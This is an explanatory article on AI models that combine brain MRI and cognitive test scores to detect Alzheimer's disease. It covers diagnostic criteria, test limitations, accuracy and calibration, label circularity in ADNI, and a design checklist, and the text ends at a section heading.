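# Combining MRI and cognitive tests in AI detection of Alzheimer's disease: accuracy, calibration and the risk of over-trust

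## What the scans, the tests and the models measure

Alzheimer's disease is a progressive brain disease and the most common cause of dementia. Most AI systems built to detect it use magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the brain, scores from tests of memory and thinking, or both. Developers train these models on the records of people whom doctors have already diagnosed. For a new patient, the model returns a probability, such as an 80% chance of Alzheimer's dementia.

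A single-source model uses either the MRI scan or the cognitive test scores. A combined model uses both, which the literature calls multimodal fusion. Combined models are usually more accurate in published comparisons, but doctors may have used the same test scores to make the diagnosis that the model must predict, which could inflate the model's accuracy. A more accurate model may still give the wrong probabilities.

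### The disease, the syndrome and the stages

Dementia is a decline in memory, language or other thinking abilities severe enough to disrupt daily life. Alzheimer's disease (AD) is one of several diseases that cause it. The hallmarks of AD are clumps of the protein fragment beta-amyloid outside neurons and tangles of the protein tau inside them. The Alzheimer's Association's *2026 Alzheimer's Disease Facts and Figures* (2026) attributes 60% to 80% of dementia cases to AD.

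The disease and the syndrome often occur without each other. Some people carry plaques and tangles for decades and never develop symptoms, while others have typical symptoms but a different disease. The Alzheimer's Association cites an autopsy study of 447 older people whose symptoms had pointed to Alzheimer's dementia. Alzheimer's was the only disease found in 3% of the brains. In 82% it occurred alongside at least one other dementia-causing disease, and the remaining 15% showed a different cause altogether.

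Specialists disagree about whether biology alone is enough to define Alzheimer's disease (AD). *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) defines AD by its biology, so an abnormal amyloid scan or an equivalent test establishes the disease even in a person with no symptoms. The International Working Group also requires matching symptoms. Thirty-one Belgian experts take this second view for routine care in *Biomarker-Based Diagnosis and Care Pathways for Alzheimer's Disease* (Van Langenhove, Van Mossevelde and colleagues, 2026). They point out that a 65-year-old man with amyloid in his brain has a 21.9% lifetime risk of AD dementia, compared with 12.9% for a man without it. Most AI datasets follow neither definition and usually label a person "AD" when clinicians judged the person's dementia to be due to Alzheimer's disease, often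 without an amyloid test.

These datasets sort people into three groups. Cognitively normal (CN) participants have no measurable impairment. People with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) have a measurable decline in memory or thinking but still live independently. People in the AD group have dementia. The 2024 criteria use a finer scale, from 0 to 6, for people on the Alzheimer's continuum. People in stage 1 have abnormal biology but no symptoms, stage 3 corresponds roughly to MCI, and stages 4 to 6 are mild, moderate and severe dementia.

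MCI is a difficult category because the people in it have very different outcomes. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, estimates that 10% to 15% of memory-impaired MCI patients in clinical samples progress to Alzheimer's dementia each year, compared with a base rate of 1% to 2%. In *Is the MMSE enough for MCI?*, D'Ignazio, Carlucci and colleagues (2025) reported studies in which 14.4% to 55.6% of people with MCI returned to normal.

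### How a memory clinic reaches a diagnosis

No single test is enough to diagnose AD. The Belgian experts recommend a stepwise process that starts in primary care with the patient's history, a physical examination, a short cognitive test, blood tests for other causes such as thyroid disease, and a brain scan. An informant, usually a relative, describes changes that the patient may not notice. A specialist clinic then adds longer neuropsychological testing. Doctors look for amyloid only if the findings fit AD, either in spinal fluid or with positron emission tomography (PET), a scan in which a radioactive tracer binds to amyloid plaques.

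Blood tests are changing this last step. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the first ones in 2025. Van Langenhove and colleagues want clinics to use them for triage, with spinal fluid tests or PET scans to resolve unclear results. Demand for amyloid testing comes from lecanemab and donanemab, two drugs that remove amyloid and modestly slow decline. Doctors may prescribe them only after confirming that amyloid is present, and patients need MRI scans before and during treatment for safety.

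Everyday practice is less thorough. *Real-World Patient Eligibility for Alzheimer's Disease Anti-Amyloid Therapy* (Rosenberg, Rennie and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,126 patients who had their first diagnostic visit at seven memory clinics in Stockholm between 2016 and 2022. Clinicians analysed spinal fluid from only 43% of them. They diagnosed the others from interviews, tests and a scan, which is much the same evidence that an AI model gets.

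### What structural MRI shows

Structural MRI shows brain anatomy in detail. A radiologist can judge shrinkage by eye, and software can measure the volume of a region or the thickness of the cortex, the brain's outer layer. In AD, shrinkage usually starts in the medial (inner) temporal lobe. This area contains the hippocampus, which is central to forming memories, and the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Parietal and frontal areas shrink later. Schneuwly Diaz, Baghirova and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation-free transformer learning enables robust Alzheimer's disease prediction and calibrated uncertainty quantification*, found that people with AD had a thinner cortex than CN people in every age band, including the youngest, 55 to 64.

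Scans distinguish established Alzheimer's disease (AD) from good health quite well. According to *It Is Time to Study Overlapping Molecular and Circuit Pathophysiologies*, a systematic review found that medial temporal shrinkage identified 85% of people with AD and correctly ruled it out in 88% of healthy people. However, clinics seldom have to make this easy distinction.

An MRI scan is less informative early in the disease. In families with rare mutations that almost always cause Alzheimer's, amyloid rises on average about 19 years before the expected start of symptoms, while brain shrinkage begins only about 5 years before. The Radiological Society of North America and American College of Radiology (2026) warn in *Alzheimer's Disease* that an MRI scan may look normal in the early stages.

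Structural MRI also cannot show amyloid or tau. Jack and colleagues class it as a marker of damage that occurs in many brain diseases. One of these is limbic-predominant age-related TDP-43 encephalopathy (LATE), in which a different protein, TDP-43, accumulates. LATE shrinks the hippocampus and impairs memory, mostly in people over 80. *The role of brain MR and FDG-PET* reports LATE changes in 20% of older people living in the community, and *Enrichment of patients with concomitant limbic-predominant age-related TDP-43 encephalopathy (LATE)* reports them in up to half of people with advanced Alzheimer's. A small hippocampus is therefore good evidence of disease but weaker evidence that the disease is Alzheimer's.

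Doctors also order the scan to look for tumours, bleeding under the skull and damage from small strokes, all of which can impair thinking. A model trained only to tell AD from CN has no category for any of them.

### What the cognitive tests measure

The most common short test is the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), which takes 7 to 10 minutes and is scored from 0 to 30, where lower is worse. *Effects of synchronous versus sequential scalp acupuncture and transcutaneous auricular vagus nerve*, a trial in stroke patients, lists 10 points for knowing the date and place, 3 for repeating words, 5 for attention and calculation, 3 for recalling the words later, and 9 for language, commands and drawing. Only 3 points therefore depend on memory after a delay, although memory usually fails first in AD. The length of the delay also varies, because it depends on how long the patient takes to do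 the calculation task.

The MMSE is better at detecting dementia than MCI. According to *Baseline FDG-PET Brain hypometabolism as a predictive biomarker of cognitive decline*, a cut-off of 24 detects about 87% of dementia cases. In the MCI studies that D'Ignazio and colleagues compiled, similar cut-offs detected between 17% and 76% of cases.

Highly educated people can lose a good deal of ability and still score well, while people with little schooling can score badly even when healthy. Among people with at least 16 years of education, the usual cut-off caught 66% of dementia cases and 45% of cases of cognitive impairment. *Clock Drawing Test Performance in Rural Vietnam* cites earlier work there in which the standard cut-off overstated impairment among people with little or no formal education. Some researchers therefore adjust the threshold for schooling. The stroke trial set it at 17 for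 people who could not read and had never been to school, 20 for those with primary schooling and 24 for everyone else.

The language of a cognitive test can also affect the score. *The Impact of Language Mismatch on Mini Mental State Examination Scores* (Hoang, Strong and colleagues, 2025) found that taking the MMSE in a language other than one's first had a less negative effect on the score as years of education rose. The study used data from ADNI, the American cohort on which developers most often train their models. Only 32 of its 2,202 participants took the test in a language other than their first, so models trained on ADNI have very few such cases to learn from.

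Mood is harder to correct for. Depression can impair attention, memory and planning, and D'Ignazio and colleagues report that in some people with mild cognitive impairment, the deficits shrink or disappear when the depression lifts.

For the Clinical Dementia Rating (CDR), a clinician interviews the patient and an informant separately, then rates six areas from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe). The Knight ADRC, the Alzheimer research centre at Washington University in St. Louis that trains raters, lists the areas as memory, orientation, judgement and problem solving, community affairs, home and hobbies, and personal care. An overall rating of 0.5 means very mild dementia and 1 means mild dementia. The sum of boxes (CDR-SB) adds the six ratings to give a finer score from 0 to 18. *The iADRS as an integrated measure of cognition and function* classifies scores from 4.5 to 9 as mild dementia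 and scores of 16 or more as severe dementia.

The CDR takes about 90 minutes, according to the instrument review *Clinical Dementia Rating Scale (CDR)*. It asks about change in a person's daily life, so schooling should affect it less than it affects the MMSE, provided that the informant knows the patient well. However, its closeness to the diagnosis is a drawback when it is used as a model input. In HABS-HD, a US ageing study, staff use the CDR-SB to help assign the diagnosis. Participants with MCI generally score 0.5 to 2 and those with dementia 2.5 or more, according to *Plasma p-tau181 moderates the association between ten-year atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease risk*. A model that receives the CDR-SB in that study is given some of the information used to set the diagnosis it must predict, a problem known as label circularity.

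Drug trials tend to use the cognitive part of the Alzheimer's Disease Assessment Scale (ADAS-Cog). A trained rater spends 30 to 60 minutes on 11 tasks covering memory, language and practical skills, and the score runs from 0 to 70, where higher is worse. A 13-item version adds delayed word recall and a number-cancellation or maze task, which extend the range to 85, according to *Plasma miRNAs associated with cognitive impairment and brain hypometabolism*.

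Delayed recall can also be tested on its own. In the Rey Auditory Verbal Learning Test, the patient hears a list of 15 words several times and must repeat it from memory, typically 20 to 30 minutes later. In the Stockholm data, this test separated the early stages more sharply than the MMSE did. Patients with complaints but no measurable decline recalled 9.9 words on average, those with MCI 4.8 and those with dementia 2.4. The corresponding MMSE means were 28.8, 27.3 and 25.3. The first two groups differed by about 1.6 standard deviations in recall and about 0.85 on the MMSE. Some of that advantage may be circular, since the clinics used neuropsychological tests to help reach their diagnoses.

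### Why combine them

An MRI scan measures brain structure and a cognitive test measures function, and each can catch patients the other misses. A retired professor may score 29 on the MMSE while her hippocampus is visibly shrinking. A man in the early stages of the disease may have a normal scan but recall none of the words on a memory test. A normal scan can also prevent a false alarm when a healthy woman with three years of schooling scores 20 on the MMSE.

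MRI and cognitive tests are both routine in principle. In Stockholm, however, 74% of the patients with a scan had computed tomography (CT), the X-ray method that primary care usually uses first, and only 26% had MRI. A model that requires MRI would lack its main input for most of those patients. Long test batteries are also in short supply. Krigel's *Improving Prediction of Alzheimer's Disease with AI* describes a workaround in which researchers at the University of California, San Francisco trained a model to predict cognitive scores from one MRI scan and basic demographic data. Krigel also notes that deep learning models usually capture differences in cognition poorly from MRI alone.

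Combining MRI with cognitive tests helps most when they mislead on different patients, but sometimes they mislead on the same one. An 85-year-old with LATE, for example, has a small hippocampus and a poor memory, which both wrongly suggest Alzheimer's. A combined model is likely to assign a higher probability to this wrong diagnosis than a model using either source alone. Only a test for amyloid or tau could reveal the mistake.

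### The three cohorts

Most of these models are trained or tested on three research cohorts. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) is an American study that follows volunteers with repeated scans, cognitive tests and, for many, spinal fluid tests or PET. The Australian Imaging, Biomarkers and Lifestyle study (AIBL) uses similar recruitment methods and clinical protocols. OASIS-3, the third release of the Open Access Series of Imaging Studies from Washington University, focuses on the preclinical phase, before symptoms appear, so it has more CN participants and fewer with AD. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues used data from 1,776 people in ADNI, 1,286 in AIBL and 1,078 in OASIS-3.

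Patients at a memory clinic in Stockholm were 77 years old on average, and half had high blood pressure. Mild cognitive impairment (MCI) was present in 62% of them, a group that comparisons of Alzheimer's disease (AD) with cognitively normal (CN) people leave out.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 people, 100 of whom have Alzheimer's dementia, and a model performs as well as medial temporal shrinkage did in the systematic review.

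| | Has AD dementia | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers "AD" | 85 | 108 | 193 |
| Model answers "not AD" | 15 | 792 | 807 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model correctly identifies, here 85 of 100, or 85%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model correctly classifies as not having it, here 792 of 900, or 88%. Accuracy is the share of all people whom the model classifies correctly, here 877 of 1,000, or 87.7%. A model that classified everyone as "not AD" would have a higher accuracy, 90%.

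To interpret a result, a doctor needs the predictive values. The positive predictive value is the share of "AD" answers that are right, here 85 of 193, or 44%. The negative predictive value is the share of "not AD" answers that are right, here 792 of 807, or 98%. Both depend on how common the condition is. With 100 patients and 100 healthy people, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 88%. For this reason, Jack and colleagues insist on measuring a biomarker test's accuracy in the population where doctors will use it. They ask for at least 90% accuracy from any such test used for diagnosis, judged against plaques at autopsy or an approved substitute such as amyloid PET. This is a stricter standard than the one usually used for AI models.

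All these figures depend on the threshold at which a probability becomes an "AD" answer. A lower threshold finds more patients but raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) avoids choosing a threshold by covering all of them. It equals the chance that the model ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues compared seven models at telling AD from CN in ADNI, and their AUCs ranged from 0.913 to 0.935.

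AUC depends only on how a model ranks the cases. Halving every probability would leave the AUC unchanged, but a patient whose real risk was 80% would be told 40%. Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the people to whom a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 80%, about 80% have the condition. According to Schneuwly Diaz and colleagues, developers mostly train and judge their models on how well they separate the groups, and rarely check whether the individual probabilities are reliable.

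## Choosing what the model should detect and how the true answer is established

A model's output of 80% is the probability of whatever the training labels recorded. If the labels came from doctors' diagnoses, 80% is the chance that those doctors would diagnose Alzheimer's dementia, but if they came from amyloid scans, it is the chance that the person has amyloid in the brain. Papers often call both "AD". The target also determines which inputs are fair to use, because a measurement used to establish the true answer will predict it well without adding any information.

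### Four possible targets

Most developers use the diagnosis that a clinician made around the time of the scan as the true answer. Research cohorts record it for every participant, and a memory clinic can act on it. An input is fair if the clinician did not rely on it, such as the volume of the hippocampus in a study where doctors diagnosed from interviews and tests. Cognitive scores are usually unfair inputs because clinicians seldom diagnose without them. Clinicians also make mistakes, and a model trained on their diagnoses learns those mistakes. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, a review of the field, puts the accuracy of ordinary clinical assessment at 70% to 85%.

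A developer can instead train the model to predict later decline, for example whether a person with MCI will have dementia in three years. BrainSee, a commercial program, makes this kind of prediction. The model can use everything recorded at the first visit, including cognitive scores, because the outcome is not yet known. The inputs and the outcome still overlap somewhat, because clinicians will use the same tests at the later visit. A patient who starts one point above a cut-off has to lose only a point or two to count as having declined. Brain scans can also help predict decline. The protocol for the first phase of ADNI describes an earlier drug trial in 769 people with MCI, in which 16% a year developed Alzheimer's dementia. Among those who had MRI scans, the half with the smaller hippocampi progressed faster.

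A model can be trained to predict amyloid or tau status, which doctors cannot judge from an interview. In *Comparative analysis of multimodal biomarkers for amyloid-beta positivity detection in Alzheimer's disease*, researchers in Denmark and Norway trained small neural networks to predict amyloid status in 2,511 people from ADNI and 854 from a Norwegian cohort. They defined positive status by a PET signal above a set level in ADNI and by the ratio of two amyloid fragments in spinal fluid in the Norwegian cohort. They excluded amyloid measurements from the inputs after finding that spinal-fluid amyloid alone reproduced the PET result with an AUC of 0.98. MMSE and CDR-SB were fair inputs because nobody had used them to determine amyloid status, but they were the weakest predictors. Other spinal-fluid markers, mainly tau, predicted amyloid best, followed by brain imaging. MRI measurements combined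 with age, sex and education gave an average AUC of 0.836 for unimpaired Norwegians, in a test group of at most 88 people.

Autopsy gives the most direct answer, and a model trained to predict autopsy findings can fairly use any measurement made during life. But few people donate their brains, and those who do may die years after their last scan, by which time the disease has advanced. PET therefore usually stands in for autopsy. Jack and colleagues cite a study of people who died within a year of an amyloid PET scan, in which doctors reading the scans by eye identified 96% of those with moderate or frequent plaques, with no false positives.

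These targets can give different answers for the same person. Kun Zhao and colleagues ran several MRI-based models on 3,258 scans and examined their shared errors. According to RSNA's *How Well Can AI-Based CAD Models Identify Alzheimer's Disease?*, the models classified 223 of the 1,391 people with a clinical diagnosis of AD as healthy. Those 223 had about as much amyloid and tau as the correctly classified patients, but little brain shrinkage and better MMSE scores. Zhao attributes this to resilience, some brains' ability to withstand the disease. Adding the MMSE would probably not have corrected these errors, since the patients' scores also looked fairly healthy.

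### How ADNI assigned its labels

Label circularity is easiest to trace in ADNI because the study published its rules. The first phase, ADNI-1, planned to enrol 200 CN people, 400 with MCI and 200 with mild AD, all aged 55 to 90. At the screening visit, staff gave each volunteer the MMSE, the CDR and a test called Logical Memory II, in which the person hears a short story and retells it after a delay. The ADNI protocol set these limits for each group:

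| | CN | MCI | AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMSE (0 to 30) | 24 to 30 | 24 to 30 | 20 to 26 |
| Overall CDR | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 or 1 |
| Story recall (0 to 25), with 16 or more years of education | 9 or more | 8 or less | 8 or less |
| Physician's judgement | No significant impairment | Memory loss without dementia | Probable Alzheimer's dementia |

The cut-off for story recall is lower for people with less schooling. The physician also has to judge some cases, such as a person with an MMSE of 25, a CDR of 0.5 and poor story recall, who fits both the MCI and the AD column. ADNI has changed the details from phase to phase, but its *Study Cohort Information* still gives the CDR, the MMSE and Logical Memory as the basis for all three groups.

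These criteria don't include brain shrinkage. Staff used the screening scan to exclude people with strokes, infections or other lesions, so hippocampal volume is a fair input for predicting ADNI's labels. The MMSE and the CDR are not fair inputs, because the criteria use them to assign those labels.

The circularity arises when a developer trains a model on ADNI data, with the test scores as inputs and the group labels as the answers to predict. The easiest way for the model to match the labels is to recover the cut-offs that ADNI's staff used to sort people into groups. The model then also does well on people who were not in the training data, because the staff sorted them with the same cut-offs.

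Splitting the data by person prevents ordinary data leakage, in which scans from one person end up in both the training set and the test set, but it does not remove label circularity. Testing the model in a second cohort may not remove it either, if doctors there used similar tests to make the diagnosis, as they did in AIBL.

The same problem affects autism screening. In two widely used public datasets, a questionnaire score determines the label, and many developers also give the model the questionnaire answers as input. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of such models, concludes that they reconstruct the rule that generated the labels rather than discover an independent pattern. ADNI is a milder case because physicians' judgement also shaped its labels.

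### A toy rule and six invented patients

Suppose the doctors in a small study follow a simplified version of the ADNI rule: people with a CDR of 0 are diagnosed as CN, people with a CDR of 0.5 and an MMSE of 24 or more are diagnosed with MCI, and everyone else is diagnosed with AD. The study enrols six people, and each has an amyloid scan after being diagnosed.

| Patient | MMSE | CDR | Hippocampus | Doctors' label | Amyloid |
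|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 29 | 0 | Normal | CN | No |
| Ben | 28 | 0 | Small | CN | Yes |
| Carla | 26 | 0.5 | Normal | MCI | No |
| Dev | 25 | 0.5 | Small | MCI | Yes |
| Elsa | 22 | 1 | Small | AD | Yes |
| Frank | 21 | 1 | Small | AD | No |

A model given only hippocampal size can get at most three of the six labels right, for instance by answering "CN" for a normal hippocampus and "AD" for a small one. A model given the MMSE and the CDR gets all six right after learning two cut-offs. A combined model also gets all six right, and its developer could report that adding cognitive tests to MRI raised accuracy from 50% to 100%.

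If the developer shuffled the scans, so that Ana's scan went to Frank and Ben's to Carla, the combined model would still get all six people right, because its accuracy depends entirely on the cognitive test scores.

The ranking reverses if the target is amyloid. If a label of MCI or AD counts as a prediction of amyloid, the model that copied the doctors' rule is right about Ana, Dev and Elsa and wrong about the other three. Predicting amyloid from a small hippocampus gives the wrong answer only for Frank, whose hippocampus may have shrunk because of LATE. The mechanism is the same with real scans, although they predict amyloid much less reliably than the scans in this made-up group.

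### What happened in a real model

Nicolae and Mocanu (2026), in *Anatomical Grounding and Leakage-Aware Multimodal Contrastive Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Classification*, tested how much of a combined model's accuracy could come from this shortcut. They used 1,075 ADNI-1 scans from 982 people, about 289 of them labelled CN, 507 MCI and 279 AD. They also graded the clinical variables by leakage risk:

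- High: CDR-SB, MMSE, ADAS-Cog and immediate recall on the Rey word list.
- Medium: amyloid and tau in spinal fluid, and PET measurements.
- Low: volumes of the hippocampus, the entorhinal cortex, the middle temporal region and the whole brain, along with age and APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of AD.

The top group is mixed, since CDR-SB is nearly the label itself, whereas the Rey word list is not among ADNI-1's enrolment criteria. Nicolae and Mocanu trained models with the cognitive scores and with the brain volumes, which are at opposite ends of their scale. They left out the spinal-fluid group because only about 14% of the records had those values.

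Their model has an image part, a neural network that processes 90 slices of each scan, and a table part that processes four numbers. They first trained the two parts to produce similar internal codes for the same person and different codes for different people, a method called contrastive learning. They then trained one classifier on the image code alone and another on both codes. For the final test they set aside 63 scans, 21 from each group, from people who were not in the training data. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each accuracy is with so few scans.

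| Classifier | CN, MCI or AD (63 scans) | MCI or CN (42 scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Images only | 58.7% (46.4 to 70.0) | |
| Images and brain volumes | 73.0% (61.0 to 82.4) | 78.6% (64.1 to 88.3) |
| Images and cognitive scores | 87.3% (76.9 to 93.4) | 83.3% (69.4 to 91.7) |
| Image part alone, after training alongside volumes | | 73.8% (58.9 to 84.7) |
| Image part alone, after training alongside cognitive scores | | 52.4% (37.7 to 66.6) |

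Adding cognitive scores to the images raised three-way accuracy by almost 29 points, to 87.3%. The intervals with and without the scores do not overlap, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Nicolae and Mocanu attribute it to leakage and treat 87.3% as an upper bound, not as evidence that the model got better at interpreting scans.

However, 87.3% is probably too low to be an upper bound. Under the protocol, every CN participant has an overall CDR of 0 and every participant with MCI has 0.5, so a single cut-off on CDR-SB should separate the two groups almost perfectly. The combined model got 35 of 42 right, so it seems to have learned only part of this rule, and a simpler model might have learned more.

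The study also did not test a model that used only the cognitive scores, so it is unclear whether the scan contributed anything to the 87.3%.

The gain from brain volumes is harder to interpret, because it amounts to nine more correct answers out of 63 and the intervals overlap. The volumes also come from MRI, so they are not a second source of evidence. If the gain is real, the image part of the model had missed anatomy that standard software can measure. Nicolae and Mocanu chose a light two-dimensional network even though a three-dimensional one was about 20 points more accurate in an early comparison. A weak image part makes any added input look more valuable. Adding all the clinical data to Weichen Huang's 2023 model, on which they based theirs, raised accuracy by only about 8 points, from 76.1% to 83.8%. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Huang tested on individual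 slices and the clinical data included the baseline diagnosis.

Nicolae and Mocanu regard the last two rows of the table as their main finding. In both, the image part received no clinical data at test time, and the training runs differed only in what accompanied the images. The image part told MCI from CN in 31 of 42 cases after training alongside brain volumes, but in only 22, little better than chance, after training alongside cognitive scores. They suggest that because cognitive scores almost determine the label, training with them does little to make the image part detect shrinkage, whereas it can match volumes only by detecting the anatomy.

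If this is right, circular inputs inflate the reported accuracy and also keep the image part of the model from learning much. A hospital using the model without a patient's test scores would then be relying on that poorly trained part. The evidence is thin, though. The gap is nine scans, each result comes from a single training run, and the p-value is about 0.04. Nicolae and Mocanu call the effect "suggestive rather than established". Repeating the training from several random starting points would show how much of the gap is due to chance.

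The researchers also made heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the model's answers. On many slices, the maps highlighted plausible regions, such as the fluid-filled ventricles or the temporal lobes. On others, they highlighted the skull, neck, eye sockets or empty background. In the two published examples, both from people with AD, the model answered correctly with confidences of 0.974 and 0.997, although in one of them the highlighted area extended outside the brain. High confidence therefore did not mean that the model had relied on the relevant anatomy. The researchers inspected the maps by eye and did not count how often they highlighted areas outside the brain.

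Cropping each scan to the medial temporal lobe raised image-only accuracy from 58.7% to 65.1%. That is four more scans classified correctly, a difference well within the range of chance.

### When copying the clinician is useful

Clinicians use cognitive tests too, and Nicolae and Mocanu accept that the scores are legitimate clinical inputs that a working system may well include. Specialists are scarce, and a tool that reproduced their judgement cheaply could help a general practitioner decide whom to refer.

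How much work such a tool saves depends on the time and staff needed to collect its inputs. The CDR interview is long, needs a trained rater and accounts for most of the diagnostic work, so a model that requires CDR-SB saves very little. A model that predicted a specialist's full assessment from a ten-minute MMSE and a scan the patient needed anyway would be more useful. The developer would have to show that its predictions match specialists' assessments in the clinics that would use it, because a model that has learned ADNI's cut-offs may match only the assessments of ADNI's staff.

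High agreement with clinicians would show that the tool can stand in for them on similar patients, but not that those patients have Alzheimer's disease. Autopsies show that some patients diagnosed with Alzheimer's had a different disease, and a tool that always agreed with clinicians would repeat every one of those errors. Agreement also would not show that the scan was worth doing, which requires a comparison with the cognitive test scores alone. When clinicians' labels are the standard of truth, a study cannot show that a model trained on them is better than the clinicians.

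### Defining the disease by its biology

For most of the twentieth century, doctors recognised Alzheimer's by its symptoms (Terman, 2026, *Biomarkers, diagnosis, and the meaning of disease*). For its AD group, ADNI-1 used the 1984 criteria, which the Alzheimer's Association helped to produce. Revisions in 2011, 2018 and 2024 gave biological measurements a growing role. The 2018 research framework required both abnormal amyloid and abnormal tau, whereas the 2024 criteria, by Jack and colleagues, accept a single abnormal result from an approved amyloid PET scan, a spinal-fluid ratio or a sufficiently accurate blood test. The same cohort can therefore contain different numbers of people with "AD" under the 2018 and 2024 rules.

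The three-way choice between CN, MCI and AD also fits poorly with the 2024 criteria, which define Alzheimer's as a disease by its biology and treat MCI as a degree of impairment. A person can therefore have both, and most people with abnormal amyloid pass through MCI if they live long enough to decline. A model that must choose between "MCI" and "AD" classifies people by how impaired they are. A developer who follows the 2024 criteria would need two outputs, one for whether the person has the disease and one for the stage of their symptoms.

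Changing the target in this way also changes which inputs are fair. Amyloid PET, spinal-fluid amyloid and p-tau217, a form of the tau protein that rises in the blood at about the time amyloid PET becomes abnormal, become circular inputs because they help define the disease. MRI and cognitive tests become fair inputs because they play no part in the definition, but they also become weaker ones, since both mostly detect damage that many other diseases can cause.

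The International Working Group rejects diagnosing AD from biomarkers alone. In *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct*, Dubois, Villain and colleagues (2024) explain its position that a cognitively normal person with abnormal amyloid is "at risk" but does not have AD. They cite research cohorts in which only 17% of such people progressed to MCI within six years. The group uses the term "presymptomatic AD" only for people whose biomarker pattern indicates that symptoms are near.

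Jack and colleagues compare early Alzheimer's to a slow-growing tumour that doctors can find before it causes symptoms. They do not think the early changes are harmless just because many people die of something else first. They point to Down syndrome, which causes overproduction of amyloid. Almost everyone with Down syndrome has Alzheimer's changes by their mid-40s, and one study put their lifetime risk of dementia at 95%. Dubois and colleagues agree that the comparison fits Down syndrome and the rare inherited forms of Alzheimer's, where symptoms are almost certain. They argue that it fails for the common form, where most carriers of amyloid never become ill. They add that, by the same logic, new tests for other proteins could lead doctors to diagnose a healthy older person with two or three brain diseases at once.

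The two sides' figures measure different things. Jack and colleagues examined 34 people who had a positive amyloid scan while cognitively normal, later developed MCI or dementia, and had an autopsy. Of these, 32 had substantial Alzheimer's changes. This supports the view that a positive scan detects the real disease process, but the study included only people who declined, so it cannot show how many people with positive scans will decline. The 17% figure estimates this, but over only six years.

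The two sides differ less in practice than in their definitions. Jack and colleagues advise against testing people without symptoms outside research, and both sides would diagnose AD in a patient with typical memory loss and abnormal biomarkers. *From clinical judgment to biology* (2026), written by a clinician, calls the International Working Group's approach more prudent for everyday care. For a developer, the disagreement is about cognitively normal people with amyloid, whom Jack and colleagues would label as having AD and the International Working Group would not. A model trained on MRI and cognitive scores will have difficulty classifying these people under either definition, because their scans and scores often look normal.

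### Blood tests as the true answer

Until recently, few datasets could use a biological label because it required PET or a spinal tap. Blood tests are making it affordable. The FDA has now cleared four, according to Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer's* (2026). Fujirebio's Lumipulse test, cleared in May 2025, measures the ratio of p-tau217 to an amyloid fragment. Roche and Eli Lilly's Elecsys pTau181 followed in October 2025. In August 2026 the agency cleared PrecivityAD2 and Elecsys pTau217. PrecivityAD2 is for adults with cognitive symptoms, according to Thompson's *FDA approves first Alzheimer's blood test for Americans as young as 40* (2026), and Elecsys pTau217 is for people aged 55 and over with cognitive decline.

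A developer who treats one of these tests as the true answer inherits its errors. Regulators approved spinal-fluid tests because their results agreed with amyloid PET, which in turn agrees with autopsy. Jack and colleagues report that two approved spinal-fluid tests detected 88% and 85% of PET-positive people. They also report that the accuracy of various blood tests, judged against PET or spinal fluid, ranges from 60% to over 90%. If a model detected amyloid perfectly but was graded against a blood test that is right 90% of the time, it would appear to be 90% accurate. A worse model that had learned the blood test's mistakes could score higher.

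The blood test's errors are also systematic. Poor kidney function can alter the results, and a head injury can temporarily raise p-tau. If kidney disease is common in a clinic, a model trained on blood-test labels may learn to associate features of kidney patients with Alzheimer's.

Griñán Ferré, Pallàs and Franco (2026), in *Molecular and statistical weaknesses of the p-tau217/Aβ1−42 plasma ratio for alzheimer's diagnosis*, object to any use of the Lumipulse ratio as a benchmark. They argue that researchers have validated blood tests, PET, spinal fluid and clinical diagnosis largely against one another, with too little independent confirmation at autopsy, which makes the reference standard itself circular. This objection is weaker for amyloid PET than for the blood tests, because researchers have compared amyloid PET directly with autopsied brains.

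They also point out that when the amyloid fragment falls, the ratio rises by a larger percentage. A 10% drop in the fragment raises the ratio by about 11%, and a 20% drop raises it by 25%. Two people with the same p-tau217 level could be on opposite sides of the cut-off. Their most extreme example, a fourfold spread in the ratio, uses amyloid values from a different laboratory method, so it probably overstates the variation in the cleared test.

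Positive results also become less reliable where the disease is rare. Griñán Ferré and colleagues calculate that if 1% to 5% of people have it, only about 8% to 32% of positive results from a test with 90% sensitivity and specificity are correct. Blood-test labels are therefore much safer to use in a specialist clinic than in a general population sample, where a large share of the positive training cases could be mislabelled.

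One remedy is to use two cut-offs. Jack and colleagues suggest reporting results as clearly normal, clearly abnormal or indeterminate, and ordering further tests for the indeterminate cases. A developer could train only on the clear results. But if the developer also dropped the indeterminate cases from the test set, the model would look better than it is, because patients between the cut-offs are often the hardest to classify.

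### A checklist for a fair design

- State the target in one sentence, including who or what decided the true answer, from which measurements and on what date.
- List every measurement that contributed to the label. Remove these from the inputs, or report results with and without them.
- Report the accuracy of the scan alone, the cognitive scores alone and the combination, all on the same people. Any claim that the scan helps depends on the gap between the scores alone and the combination.
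- If cognitive tests must be inputs, have clinicians make the diagnosis without seeing those particular tests, or check the finished model against amyloid PET or autopsy.
- For later decline, use only measurements from the first visit, and say what happened to people who died, dropped out or returned to normal.
- For amyloid or tau status, keep other measurements of the same proteins out of the inputs. Name the test and its cut-offs, and confirm a sample of the blood results with PET or spinal fluid.
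- Show results for cognitively normal people with amyloid separately, so that readers can apply either definition of the disease.
- Split the data by person, repeat the training several times and use a large enough test set. At an accuracy of about 73%, a margin of 4 points either way takes roughly 470 people, where Nicolae and Mocanu had 63 scans.

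## Ways of combining a scan and test scores in one model

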